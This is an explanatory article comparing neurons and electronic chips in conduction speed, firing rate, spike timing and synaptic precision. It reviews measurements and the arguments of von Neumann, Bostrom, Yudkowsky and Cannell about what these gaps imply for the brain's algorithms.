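# Neurons compared with electronics in speed, firing rate and precision, and what the gap says about the brain's algorithms

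## The comparison between neurons and electronics, and what people infer from it

Animals sense, remember and decide using cells called neurons, while computers are built from electrical switches called transistors. Both pass signals through very large networks, and people have compared neurons with electronics since the first electronic computers. Signals travel much faster in electronics. A neuron signals with an action potential, or spike, which is a brief all-or-nothing pulse of voltage. The fastest spikes travel about 100 metres per second along the axon, the fibre that leads from a neuron to other cells. An electrical signal in a wire travels about 150,000 kilometres per second.

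| | Neurons | Electronics | Electronic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to 100–120 m/s in the fastest axons | about 150 million m/s in wires, 200 million m/s in glass fibre | 1 to 2 million times |
| Peak rate | about 200 spikes per second in typical neurons, 1,000 in rare types | 1 to 2 billion clock cycles per second, or more | 1 to 10 million times |
| Precision | 4.7 bits per synapse (about 26 levels) | 4 or 8 bits on many AI chips (16 or 256 levels), 32 bits in much ordinary arithmetic (4.3 billion levels) | from none to over 100 million times |

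Writers who disagree about how efficient the brain is accept roughly these speeds. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an online essay arguing that the brain is about as efficient as its energy supply permits, gives signal speeds of 100 metres per second in axons and half the speed of light in wires, and a clock rate of about a billion cycles per second for computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI who thinks the brain is very inefficient, wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that a typical neuron fires at most perhaps 200 times per second. A few rare types, such as those that bats use to echolocate, reach 1,000.

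Precision is harder to compare. It is usually measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable levels, so 8 bits means 256 levels. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives a figure of 4.7 bits for a synapse, the junction at which one neuron influences another. By that figure, a synapse has eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer levels than a 32-bit number, but more than the 4-bit numbers that some AI chips use.

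The ratios for signal speed and peak rate are similar. A signal in a fast axon travels about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, the shortest interval between spikes in the fastest neurons, and a signal in a wire travels about as far in one cycle of a one-gigahertz clock. *Brain Efficiency* points out that a signal can therefore get from one part of a brain to another in about a millisecond, and from one part of a similarly sized computer to another in about one clock cycle.

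### How a neuron works

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses. Each neuron collects signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the sending cell usually releases a chemical transmitter that crosses a narrow gap and binds to the receiving cell. This slightly raises the receiving cell's voltage at an excitatory synapse and slightly lowers it at an inhibitory one. The receiving cell adds up these changes and fires a spike if the total passes a threshold. The spike starts near the cell body, travels down the axon and sets off the same process at the next synapses. Some axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster.

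All the spikes of a neuron have about the same size and shape, so the neuron conveys information through how often it spikes and when. A strong stimulus typically raises the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, the neurobiologist Liqun Luo estimates that these rates vary by a few percent, which limits their precision to 1 part in 100 at best. Part of this variability comes from the synapse, where a spike releases transmitter only with a certain probability. Transmission takes about a millisecond at the fastest synapses.

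Most neurons in the retina, however, do not spike. They pass on a continuously varying voltage, which can carry more information than spikes can. Some neurons also connect through electrical synapses, which need no transmitter and can pass on signals in less than a millisecond.

The comparison with a chip also depends on how neurons connect and work together. A synapse grows stronger or weaker with activity, so the same structure both stores a value and applies it to the incoming signal. Neuroscientists widely believe that these changes are the basis of learning. Each neuron has on the order of 1,000 inputs and as many outputs, which lets a brain do many things at once. Luo gives the example of a tennis player who tracks a serve of up to 160 miles per hour, runs to the right spot and swings, all within a few hundred milliseconds. The figures in the table describe single parts, and a brain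 can do better by combining them. Averaging across neurons, for instance, improves precision. If 100 neurons carry the same quantity with independent errors of 1 percent, their average has an error of 1 percent divided by the square root of 100, or 0.1 percent.

### How a clocked chip works

A transistor has three terminals, and the voltage at one of them controls whether current flows between the other two. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, which outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on its inputs, and thousands of gates make a circuit that can multiply two numbers. Gates take a moment to settle, so a digital chip uses a clock. At every tick, the circuits pass on their finished results and begin the next step. A 2-gigahertz clock ticks 2 billion times per second, or once every half a billionth of a second.

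Chips with the same clock rate can differ in latency, the time one result takes, and in throughput, the number of results per second. A multiplication may need several cycles, which lengthens its latency, while many multipliers working in parallel raise the throughput. In Nautilus, Luo mixes the two by dividing a personal computer's throughput of 10 billion arithmetic operations per second by the 1,000 spikes per second of a single fast neuron, and concludes that the brain is 10 million times slower. At the average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second that Olin-Ammentorp uses, spikes reach synapses across the whole brain between 70 and 700 trillion times a second. If each arrival counts as one operation, the brain performs at least 7,000 times as many operations per second as that computer. Electronics' lead of a factor of a million or more is in latency, and it matters most for computations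 with great serial depth, meaning many steps that must happen one after another.

Chips also keep most of their memory apart from the circuits that do arithmetic. The fastest memory sits next to those circuits, but it needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of space, so designers add slower, denser memory further away. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 34 megabytes in its registers, 50 megabytes in a cache and 80 gigabytes in separate memory packages. An artificial neural network's weights, which play the role of synaptic strengths, are mostly in those packages. The chip has to load them every time the network runs, and this loading often limits the speed more than the arithmetic does.

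### From von Neumann to Yudkowsky and Soares

The comparison began as a way to explain computers. In a 1945 report on a planned machine, the EDVAC, the mathematician John von Neumann used words such as "organ" and "neuron" for its parts. He also borrowed the logical symbols that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had applied to networks of nerve cells, according to a Carleton College account of his work. Ten years later Yale University invited him to lecture on the computer and the brain, a subject that had long interested him, according to the preface by his widow Klara in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. He was too ill to travel when the lectures were due, but he kept working on the manuscript until he died in February 1957. It was published unfinished in 1958, according to History of Information.

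*The Computer and the Brain* made the first systematic comparison, and its result was quite unlike today's. Von Neumann estimated that a neuron took about a hundredth of a second to respond and recover, while the vacuum tubes and transistors of his time took a millionth to a ten-millionth of a second. Electronics were therefore 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But neurons were smaller, and gave off less heat, by factors of 100 million to a billion. For a given volume or amount of heat, nerve tissue could therefore perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as the machines.

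Von Neumann used these ratios to explain how each system is organised. Small, cool, slow parts are better suited to doing many things at once, and fast but bulky parts to doing them in sequence. He added that one arrangement cannot always replace the other, because some operations need the results of earlier ones. He also remarked on how little numerical precision the brain seems to manage with.

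The lead he gave neurons has since shrunk. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that transistors have become a thousand times smaller and a hundred thousand times faster since the early days of computing, and can run on a billion times less energy. Olin-Ammentorp analyses a survey of 170 AI processors, most of which still perform fewer operations per unit of energy than a low estimate for the brain, though some that compute with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed that estimate.

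The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison differently in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would far surpass human minds. He listed ten advantages of digital minds, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Five concern hardware: the speed of the elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a group that includes reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software: programmers can edit a digital mind, add new modules and algorithms to it, copy it, give all the copies one goal, and let them share memories.

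In the best-known comparison, neurons peak at about 200 hertz and a microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Bostrom uses these signal speeds to derive a limit on brain size. If a signal must be able to travel between any two points of a brain and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way. A spike at 120 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same rule could fill 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. (That volume corresponds to signals at roughly 70 percent of the speed of light, as in glass fibre.) The human brain, at a little over a litre, has only about a hundredth of the volume the rule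 permits for spikes, so this limit is not what keeps it small.

Some entries depend heavily on what one counts. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone, based on what a person accumulates over the years. Olin-Ammentorp instead estimates what the synapses could hold, multiplying their number by 4.7 bits to get 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 400,000 times as much. Bostrom also noted that in 2014 the total computing power of a brain still compared well with that of digital computers.

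Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the speed comparison to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. They use a figure of 100 spikes per second for fast neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, defends their calculation that present hardware could in principle run human-style thought 10,000 times faster.

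### Four questions in one comparison

Von Neumann wanted to know why brains and computers are organised differently, whereas the later writers want to know how far it is possible to surpass the human brain, because the answer bears on how far and how fast AI could improve. Using the ratios in the table for that purpose conflates four questions that can have quite different answers.

Neurons can be compared with physical limits, the best that physics allows with any materials. The speed of light is the limit for signals, and the fastest axons are about three million times slower. Energy use is usually compared with the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but Cannell estimates that it is within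 a factor of about ten.

A neuron might send signals a million times more slowly than a wire and still be close to its substrate limit, the best that living cells can do with the materials they have. Cells work in salt water at body temperature and have no copper wiring. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* presents the view that physics may stop the human brain from evolving into a much more powerful one. That view is about brains made of neurons, so it could be true even if machines can still improve a great deal.

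The brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it computes and learns, can be judged by how well they use its hardware, and even poor hardware can run excellent programs. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell observes that programmers long ago got all they could out of old Atari game consoles, and that no engineer, however clever, could make one run a modern graphics engine. The honeybee may be a biological example of good algorithms on limited hardware. Its brain weighs about a milligram, yet it navigates mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do.

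The brain's algorithms face a much harder standard when they are compared with any algorithm on any hardware. Even a perfect program for the Atari would look feeble beside what a modern machine can run. Bostrom argues that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to split into parallel parts, so a brain made of slow elements cannot run them quickly, however well evolution has arranged it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates that learning could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in humans. That estimate includes gains from better training material as well as better algorithms.

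Working chips prove that switching faster than neurons do is physically possible. This does not settle what cells could achieve, and drawing a conclusion about the brain's algorithms from it requires a further premise. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) discusses the efficiency of the brain's hardware and the efficiency of the mind's software under separate headings. Even so, people use the hardware comparison to draw conclusions about the algorithms, and they reach opposite ones.

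In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that neurons waste most of their energy, even though evolution has had far longer to improve them than to improve general intelligence. He therefore expects the brain's algorithms to be poor as well, and puts them at less than 1 percent of the theoretical maximum.

*Brain Efficiency* claims that the brain's hardware, including its slow speed, is close to the best possible with about 10 watts of power. The rival inference is that if evolution tuned the hardware that closely, it probably tuned the algorithms closely too.

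## Measured conduction speeds, firing rates and spike timing

Yudkowsky and Cannell draw opposite conclusions from much the same figures, including a speed of 100 metres per second for axons. Only the fastest fibres in the body reach that speed, and the best-known examples run between the spinal cord and the muscles or skin. Most axons inside the brain conduct signals at least ten times more slowly. The usual figure for peak firing rate, 200 hertz, is too low for some common neurons, which can fire two or three times faster, but the average neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, produces a few spikes per second or fewer.

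### How a spike travels

At rest, the inside of an axon is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. The thin fatty membrane between them stores charge, as a capacitor does. Proteins called channels sit in the membrane, and each type lets certain ions (charged atoms) through when it opens.

A spike starts when current raises the voltage of one patch of membrane past a threshold. Sodium channels in the patch open, positively charged sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts in a fraction of a millisecond. Part of the incoming charge flows along the inside of the axon and charges the next patch. When that patch reaches its threshold, its sodium channels open and produce another full-sized pulse. Behind the spike, the sodium channels shut and potassium channels open, which lets positive charge out and brings the voltage back down. The shut sodium channels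 cannot reopen at once, so the spike does not turn back.

Physiologists took decades to agree that local currents carry the impulse forward. Ludimar Hermann and Julius Bernstein proposed the idea, but according to *Conduction in cardiac tissue. Historical reflections*, many biophysicists in the 1930s still believed that a chemical process was responsible. Alan Hodgkin made the convincing case for local currents in 1939. He altered the electrical resistance outside a nerve fibre and found that the speed of the spike changed, as it should if current has to flow through the surrounding fluid to reach the next patch of the fibre.

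A voltage change at one end of a copper wire sets up an electromagnetic field that travels along it, without a relay, at about half the speed of light, although the electrons drift slowly. An axon is a much poorer wire because its core is a salty fluid that conducts tens of millions of times less well than copper, and its membrane has to charge before the voltage can change.

Typical textbook values are 1 ohm-metre for the resistivity of the fluid and 1 microfarad per square centimetre for the capacitance of the membrane. With these values, one centimetre of bare axon, 1 micrometre thick, has a resistance of about 13 billion ohms and a capacitance of about 0.3 billionths of a farad. Their product, 4 seconds, is roughly the time the far end takes to charge. Resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so the charging time grows with the square of the distance. It is 40 milliseconds for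 a millimetre and 0.4 milliseconds for a tenth of a millimetre. An axon can therefore signal over long distances only by regenerating the pulse at short intervals. Covering a tenth of a millimetre every 0.4 milliseconds gives a speed of 0.25 metres per second, which is close to measured speeds in thin bare axons.

Myelin speeds up conduction. Support cells wrap the axon in many layers of membrane and leave short gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, where the sodium channels cluster. A stack of layers stores less charge and leaks less current than a single layer. The current from one node therefore reaches the next quickly and is still strong enough to trigger a new spike there, so the axon has to regenerate the spike only at the nodes.

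### How speed depends on thickness

A thicker axon conducts faster because its core has less resistance. In a bare axon of diameter d, the voltage from an active patch spreads over a distance of about λ = √(d·Rm / 4Ri), where Rm is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and Ri is the resistivity of the core. The membrane takes a time τ = Rm·Cm to charge, where Cm is its capacitance per unit area. Speed is proportional to λ/τ, and τ does not depend on d, so speed grows with the square root of the diameter. A bare axon must be four times as thick to conduct twice as fast. The giant axon of the squid is about half a millimetre thick and reaches only about 20 metres per second.

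Extra thickness speeds up myelinated axons more than unmyelinated ones. The resistance of a given length of core falls with the square of its diameter d, while the capacitance of the myelin depends only on the ratio of the inner diameter to the outer one. If that ratio stays fixed, the time needed to charge a length L is proportional to L²/d². The distance between nodes grows roughly in proportion to d, so a spike takes the same time to get from node to node in thick and thin axons, and its speed is proportional to diameter.

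Hursh found this relation in cats in 1939. He measured about 6 metres per second for each micrometre of outer diameter, including the myelin. A myelinated axon 4 micrometres thick should therefore conduct slightly faster than the squid's giant axon.

William Rushton supplied much of the theory in 1951 and worked out how much of a fibre's thickness should be myelin. For a fixed outer diameter, more myelin means better insulation but a narrower core. If g is the ratio of inner to outer diameter, the distance over which voltage spreads is proportional to g·√ln(1/g), which is greatest when g is about 0.6. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, a 2025 article, reports that the best ratio in simulations is about 0.7, and that anatomists find fairly constant ratios in the brains of different species. It also notes that later researchers had to revise the relation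 between structure and speed for the thin axons of the brain and spinal cord, so Hursh's rule gives only a rough estimate of their speed.

### Speeds in peripheral nerves

Before 1850, the physiologist Johannes Müller thought that nerve signals were too fast to measure. Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had detected the electrical activity of nerves, believed it was the same kind of electricity as in lifeless matter, which suggested speeds like those in metal wires. *Measurement under uncertainty* (Şerban, 2025) recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz tested this in the winter of 1849–50. He stimulated a frog's nerve at measured distances from the muscle and timed the delay before the muscle contracted, using a galvanometer whose needle swung further the longer a brief current lasted. The muscle's own delay was about the same each time, so the difference between two delays gave the time the signal took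 to travel the extra length of nerve.

Helmholtz measured a nerve conduction speed of about 27 metres per second, with individual values from 24.6 to 38.4. At 27 metres per second, an extra 5 centimetres of nerve delays the signal by just under 2 milliseconds. The result convinced Müller, and it was evidence against the idea that a nerve simply conducts electricity as a wire does.

Macefield, Gandevia and Burke (1989), in *Conduction velocities of muscle and cutaneous afferents*, measured the fastest sensory fibres in human limbs. They stimulated fibres from small muscles of the hand and foot through a fine electrode, and fibres from the skin through rings around a finger or toe. They recorded the volley of spikes at two points higher up the limb and calculated its speed between them. In the median nerve of the arm, the fastest fibres from muscle averaged 75 metres per second and the fastest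 from skin averaged 80. In the tibial nerve of the leg, the averages were 55 and 53.

Other mammals have somewhat faster fibres. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Herbert Gasser gave a range of 0.6 to 115 metres per second for the three main groups of nerve fibres. Bostrom's limit of 120 metres per second is therefore a fair upper bound, but it is about 50% higher than the highest averages in the human arm.

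Fibres without myelin conduct signals most slowly. *Conduction Properties Distinguish Unmyelinated Sympathetic Efferent Fibers and Unmyelinated Primary Afferent Fibers* reports average speeds of about 1 metre per second in a nerve of the monkey's leg, both for sensory fibres and for those that carry commands outward. Some signals can therefore travel 50 or more times faster than others in the same nerve.

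### Speeds inside the brain

Space in the skull is limited, and axons there are much thinner than the fastest fibres in the limbs. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure axons from three body donors. The axons came from white matter, the bundles of mostly myelinated axons that link distant parts of the brain. In the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, the average inner diameter in six samples from two of the brains ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 micrometres. The distribution had a long tail of thicker axons, and a deliberate search for the thickest axon in any of the bundles found one of 9 micrometres.

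An axon with a core 0.7 micrometres across and a ratio of 0.7 between inner and outer diameter is 1 micrometre thick in all. Hursh's rule gives it a speed of 6 metres per second, so a spike takes about 17 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Light in an optical fibre covers the same distance in half a nanosecond. Light is therefore about 30 million times faster than a spike in a typical long axon of the brain, which is more than ten times the ratio for the fastest axons.

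Even this may overstate the brain's conduction speed, because the measurements left out axons without myelin, which had decayed beyond recognition in the donated tissue. In one better-preserved human brain that Liewald and colleagues cite, these axons made up 16 percent of the front part of the corpus callosum and usually less than 5 percent elsewhere. Axons without myelin are far more common in grey matter, where neurons connect to their neighbours over a few millimetres. In rabbits, the slowest axons between areas of the cortex conduct at 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second. Liewald and colleagues also warn that electrodes pick up fast axons more readily than slow ones, so electrical recordings tend to overstate the typical speed.

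Surgeons who implant electrodes to locate the source of epileptic seizures can measure delays between brain areas in living people by sending a brief pulse of current into one area and recording the response in another. *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays* (Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues, 2021) analysed 774,445 such responses from 780 patients. Each response combines the travel time of the spikes with the slower reaction of the receiving neurons, so the researchers separated these effects by fitting a model of two connected groups of neurons. In patients over 15, the median travel time between areas was 10.2 milliseconds and the median speed was 3.9 metres per second. Only 16 percent of the delays exceeded 20 milliseconds.

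van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, divided the estimated length of each fibre bundle by the time to the first peak of the response. Among 74 patients, speeds along the long bundles roughly doubled with age, from 1.5–3 metres per second in children to 3–6 in adults. The short fibres between neighbouring folds of the cortex reached only 2 to 3. These figures understate the speed of the axons themselves, because the time to the peak includes the synapse and the response of the receiving cells.

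A third method avoids that problem by plotting delay against distance. Fixed delays raise the whole line, and only its slope depends on the speed. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* applies this method to the start of each response and estimates a speed of 13.2 metres per second, with a fixed delay of about 8 milliseconds. Distance explained less than 5 percent of the variation in delay, so this speed is very uncertain. If 8 of the 25 milliseconds that van Blooijs and colleagues measured in adults were also fixed, their speed estimates would rise by about half.

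Anatomical estimates also disagree. *Multiscale effects of excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis in lesioned cortical networks* cites a median of 14 metres per second for the corpus callosum, calculated from axon diameters and myelin. That is over twice the speed Hursh's rule gives for the axons that Liewald and colleagues measured. Typical speeds between distant areas of the human cortex therefore lie between about 4 and 14 metres per second, at most about a seventh of 100 metres per second.

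Some of the brain's connections are fast. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* reports that in the corpus callosum of monkeys, axons from areas for movement, touch and vision are thicker than axons from the association areas, which combine information from several sources. Larger brains also contain a small population of very thick axons that smaller brains lack. Liewald and colleagues calculate that a signal would have to travel at 30 metres per second to cover 15 centimetres, about the longest distance in a human brain, within 5 milliseconds. The thickest axons they found are fast enough, but making every axon that thick would require an impossibly large brain.

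The same contrast appears in mice. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a 2025 article, traces a touch signal from a mouse's hand to the part of the cortex that registers touch, then to the part that controls movement. The signal travels at about 3 metres per second from the hand to the touch area, but at only 0.14 from there to the movement area. Both routes include synapses, whose delays lower these figures. Still, the slower speed is close to the 0.2 metres per second estimated for thin cortical axons without myelin. The signal takes only 10 milliseconds to travel between the two areas because they are so close together.

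| Path | Speed | Time for 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest mammalian nerve fibres | 115 m/s | 0.9 ms |
| Fastest fibres from skin in the human arm | 80 m/s | 1.3 ms |
| Frog nerve (Helmholtz) | 27 m/s | 3.7 ms |
| Between human cortical areas, range of estimates | 4–14 m/s | 7–25 ms |
| Unmyelinated fibres in monkey nerve | 1 m/s | 100 ms |
| Thin unmyelinated axons in cortex | 0.2 m/s | 500 ms |
| Optical fibre | 200 million m/s | 0.0000005 ms |

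### How fast neurons can fire

The mechanism that produces a spike also limits how soon the next one can follow. Sodium channels that have just shut cannot reopen until the voltage falls again. During this absolute refractory period, no stimulus, however strong, can produce another spike. Gasser noted that the period lasts about as long as the spike. For a while afterwards, a spike requires a stronger stimulus than usual. If a spike and its recovery together take 1 millisecond, the neuron cannot fire faster than 1,000 hertz, and broader spikes lower this limit.

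Fast-spiking cells get close to that ceiling. They make up a third or more of the cortex's interneurons that inhibit nearby neurons, and their unusually quick potassium channels end each spike early. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured their maximum firing rates in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*. The human cells came from tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. The researchers kept slices of the tissue alive at close to body temperature and injected current into single cells for half a second at a time, raising the current in steps until the spikes shrank below 30 millivolts. For each cell they recorded the highest average rate over the half-second and the highest instantaneous rate, which is 1 divided by the shortest interval between two spikes.

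| Fast-spiking cells in slices | Cells | Spike width | Highest rate over half a second | Highest instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, mostly temporal cortex | 92 | 0.27 ms | 338 Hz | 453 Hz |
| Monkey, frontal and temporal cortex | 23 | 0.26 ms | 450 Hz | 611 Hz |
| Mouse, entorhinal cortex | 41 | 0.39 ms | 215 Hz | 342 Hz |
| Mouse, primary visual cortex | 45 | 0.29 ms | 415 Hz | 582 Hz |

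These are averages across cells, and the fastest human cell reached an instantaneous rate of 856 hertz. Among the human cells, a spike narrower by 0.1 milliseconds corresponded to a rate about 175 hertz higher. Spike width can't fully explain the differences in rate, because monkey cells fired faster than human cells with spikes of about the same width. Disease may have slowed the human cells. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between cells from patients with and without epilepsy, but only 13 of the cells came from patients without it.

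Cells in a slice might behave differently from cells in a working brain, so the team also recorded from awake animals. In a monkey holding its gaze on a target, the maximum firing rates of 18 probable fast-spiking cells averaged 746 hertz, and one cell reached 1,717 hertz. Each maximum depends on a cell's single shortest interval between spikes, and recording software can create a falsely short interval by assigning the spikes of two neighbouring cells to the same cell. A more reliable measure is the rate that a cell exceeded in 1 percent of its intervals, which averaged 542 hertz.

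Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which are slower. They excite other neurons and send axons to distant areas. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* (2026) describes tests on brain slices from young epilepsy patients. Pyramidal cells responded reliably to 20 pulses per second but could not keep up with 50 or 100, and their firing fell back to about the level seen at 20. This was partly due to inhibition from neighbouring cells, since the pyramidal cells fired somewhat faster when the researchers blocked it. Fast-spiking cells kept up with all three rates. The 200 hertz in the usual comparison lies between the rates these two kinds of cell can sustain.

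The highest rates occur in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Axons called mossy fibres bring signals into it and pass them to very small neurons called granule cells. Ritzau-Jost and colleagues recorded from both sides of this synapse in 2014 and found reliable transmission at up to about 1,000 hertz, with spikes that lasted only about a tenth of a millisecond at half their height. In *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* (2013), van Beugen, Gao and colleagues stimulated the senses of awake rabbits and mice and found that granule cells responded with bursts of tens of spikes at more than 800 hertz. The bursts ensured that the signal reached the next cell but lost information about exact timing.

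Kilohertz signalling requires fast synapses as well as fast spikes. According to *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a 2025 review, the sending cell needs brief spikes and quick transmitter release, and the receiving cell's receptors have to open and close rapidly. Neurons in the hearing pathway have these features, and so do some in the cerebellum and cortex. These cells can therefore signal at several times 200 hertz when a task requires it, though high rates use a lot of energy.

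### How often they actually fire

Neurons spend little time firing near their maximum rate. In recordings, cortical neurons typically average a few spikes per second. Even fast-spiking cells often fire slowly. Those in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, average about 10 hertz in resting monkeys, according to recordings from 142 cells compiled in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*.

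The true average firing rate in the cortex is probably lower than recordings suggest. An electrode outside a cell detects it only when it spikes, so recordings miss silent neurons. Experimenters also tend to look for cells that respond to their stimulus and to discard those with too few spikes to analyse. Suppose an electrode is within range of 100 neurons, of which 10 fire 5 times per second and 90 fire once every 10 seconds. A short recording may identify only the 10 faster cells and give an average of 5 hertz, while the average for all 100 is 0.59 hertz. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 0.7 spikes per second is therefore compatible with published recordings that show rates several times higher.

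The ratio of a 2 gigahertz clock rate to an average firing rate of 0.7 hertz is almost 3 billion. This is a poor measure of relative speed because the average firing rate reflects how often a neuron has a signal to send. Most gates in a chip also stay unchanged on most clock ticks, and engineers don't measure a chip's speed by how often its gates switch.

### Timing finer than the firing rate

A neuron that fires rarely can still fire at a precise moment. If a cell produces one spike in a 100-millisecond window, and the receiving cells can tell its timing to within 1 millisecond, the spike can fall in any of 100 distinguishable positions and so carry up to 6.6 bits. A neuron that signals only by its number of spikes, with a maximum rate of 100 hertz, can produce between 0 and 10 spikes in the same window. That gives 11 levels, or 3.5 bits, and may take ten spikes instead of one.

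How precisely cortical neurons time their spikes depends on their input, as Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski showed in 1995. They repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the spikes came at different times on each repetition. When it fluctuated as input from thousands of synapses does, the spike times varied by less than a millisecond between repetitions.

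The difference comes from how steeply the voltage crosses the threshold. The timing error is roughly the random variation in voltage divided by how fast the voltage is rising. With a variation of 0.2 millivolts, a slow rise of 0.1 millivolts per millisecond gives an error of 2 milliseconds, while a rise of 2 millivolts per millisecond gives an error of 0.1 milliseconds. Under constant current, the errors also accumulate from one spike to the next. The experiment shows that the part of the neuron that generates spikes can be precise. The current came from an electrode, so it bypassed the synapses, which add their own variability.

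Some animals have specialised circuits that detect much smaller time differences. Barn owls locate prey by sound and can distinguish differences of about 10 microseconds between the arrival times at their two ears, according to *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision*. Weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field they generate, detect differences of 0.4 to 1 microsecond, and single neurons in their brains respond to differences as small as 1 microsecond. In some tests, echolocating bats have detected differences as small as 10 nanoseconds, but how their neurons might do this is unknown.

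Spikes last far longer than a microsecond, so the fish has to combine many of them. If each receptor's spikes vary independently by 30 microseconds, averaging over 900 receptors reduces the error to 1 microsecond. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, a 2025 review, describes the parts that make this possible. Electrical synapses pass signals on with little variation. Coincidence detectors are neurons that compare the timing of two inputs by responding only when both arrive together. Delay lines are axons that hold one signal back so that another can catch up.

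Slow conduction is useful because it lets a short length of axon delay a signal. At 5 metres per second, a delay of 10 microseconds takes only 50 micrometres of extra axon. An electrical signal in a wire would need a detour of 1.5 kilometres for the same delay.

The field that electric fish generate also has a steady rhythm. *Dynamics of a neuronal pacemaker in the weakly electric fish Apteronotus* puts the variation in cycle length at about 1 part in 10,000, or 100 nanoseconds, which implies cycles of about a millisecond. In cortical neurons, by contrast, the variation in the intervals between spikes can exceed the average interval.

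One microsecond is 2,000 ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock, so the smallest timing differences the best neural circuits can detect are within a few thousandfold of what a chip can detect. This precision doesn't make the circuits respond any sooner, because the fish's signals still take milliseconds to travel along axons and through synapses.

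## Measured reliability and precision of synapses

Synapses are much less reliable than the part of a neuron that generates spikes, and often do not respond to a spike at all. In living mice, one common type of connection in the cortex fails about two-thirds of the time. The brain seems to control synaptic strength much more precisely. In the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, synapses with the same history vary in size by only about 10 percent.

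### What varies when a spike reaches a synapse

An axon forms most of its synapses at small swellings called boutons, which hold transmitter in membrane bubbles called vesicles. When a spike arrives, calcium flows into the bouton and binds to a sensor on the vesicles. One or more vesicles may then fuse with the outer membrane and empty into the gap between the two neurons, but often none does.

Physiologists describe transmission at a synapse with three numbers: the number of release sites N, the chance p that a spike releases a vesicle at any one site, and the response q to a single vesicle. The average response is N·p·q, and the chance of no release at all is (1 − p)^N. With ten sites and a 10 percent chance at each, a spike releases nothing 35 percent of the time. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites similar failure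 rates, 30 to 40 percent, in hippocampal cultures and the neocortex, even with as many as ten sites.

Release probability differs widely between synapses, even along one axon. Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues imaged hippocampal boutons and found that much of this difference comes from how likely each ready vesicle is to fuse, not only from how many vesicles are ready (*Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy*, 2012).

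The amount of transmitter in a vesicle also varies. The simulations in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 molecules of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, per vesicle. If the concentration is the same in every vesicle, the content grows with the cube of the diameter, so a vesicle 5 percent wider than another holds 16 percent more glutamate.

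Glutamate disperses within microseconds, so the response depends on how close the vesicle was to the receptors across the synapse. Most of the fast current flows through AMPA receptors, which can temporarily stop responding after binding glutamate. According to *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength*, about 6 AMPA receptors would open at a synapse that released transmitter at every spike of a 20-hertz train. If the synapse released transmitter at only a fifth of the spikes, the receptors would have time to recover, and the current would be three times as large.

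Each receptor is also an ion channel that opens and shuts at random. If 60 receptors each have a 30 percent chance of opening, an average of 18 will open, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. So the current varies by about 20 percent even when the transmitter release is identical.

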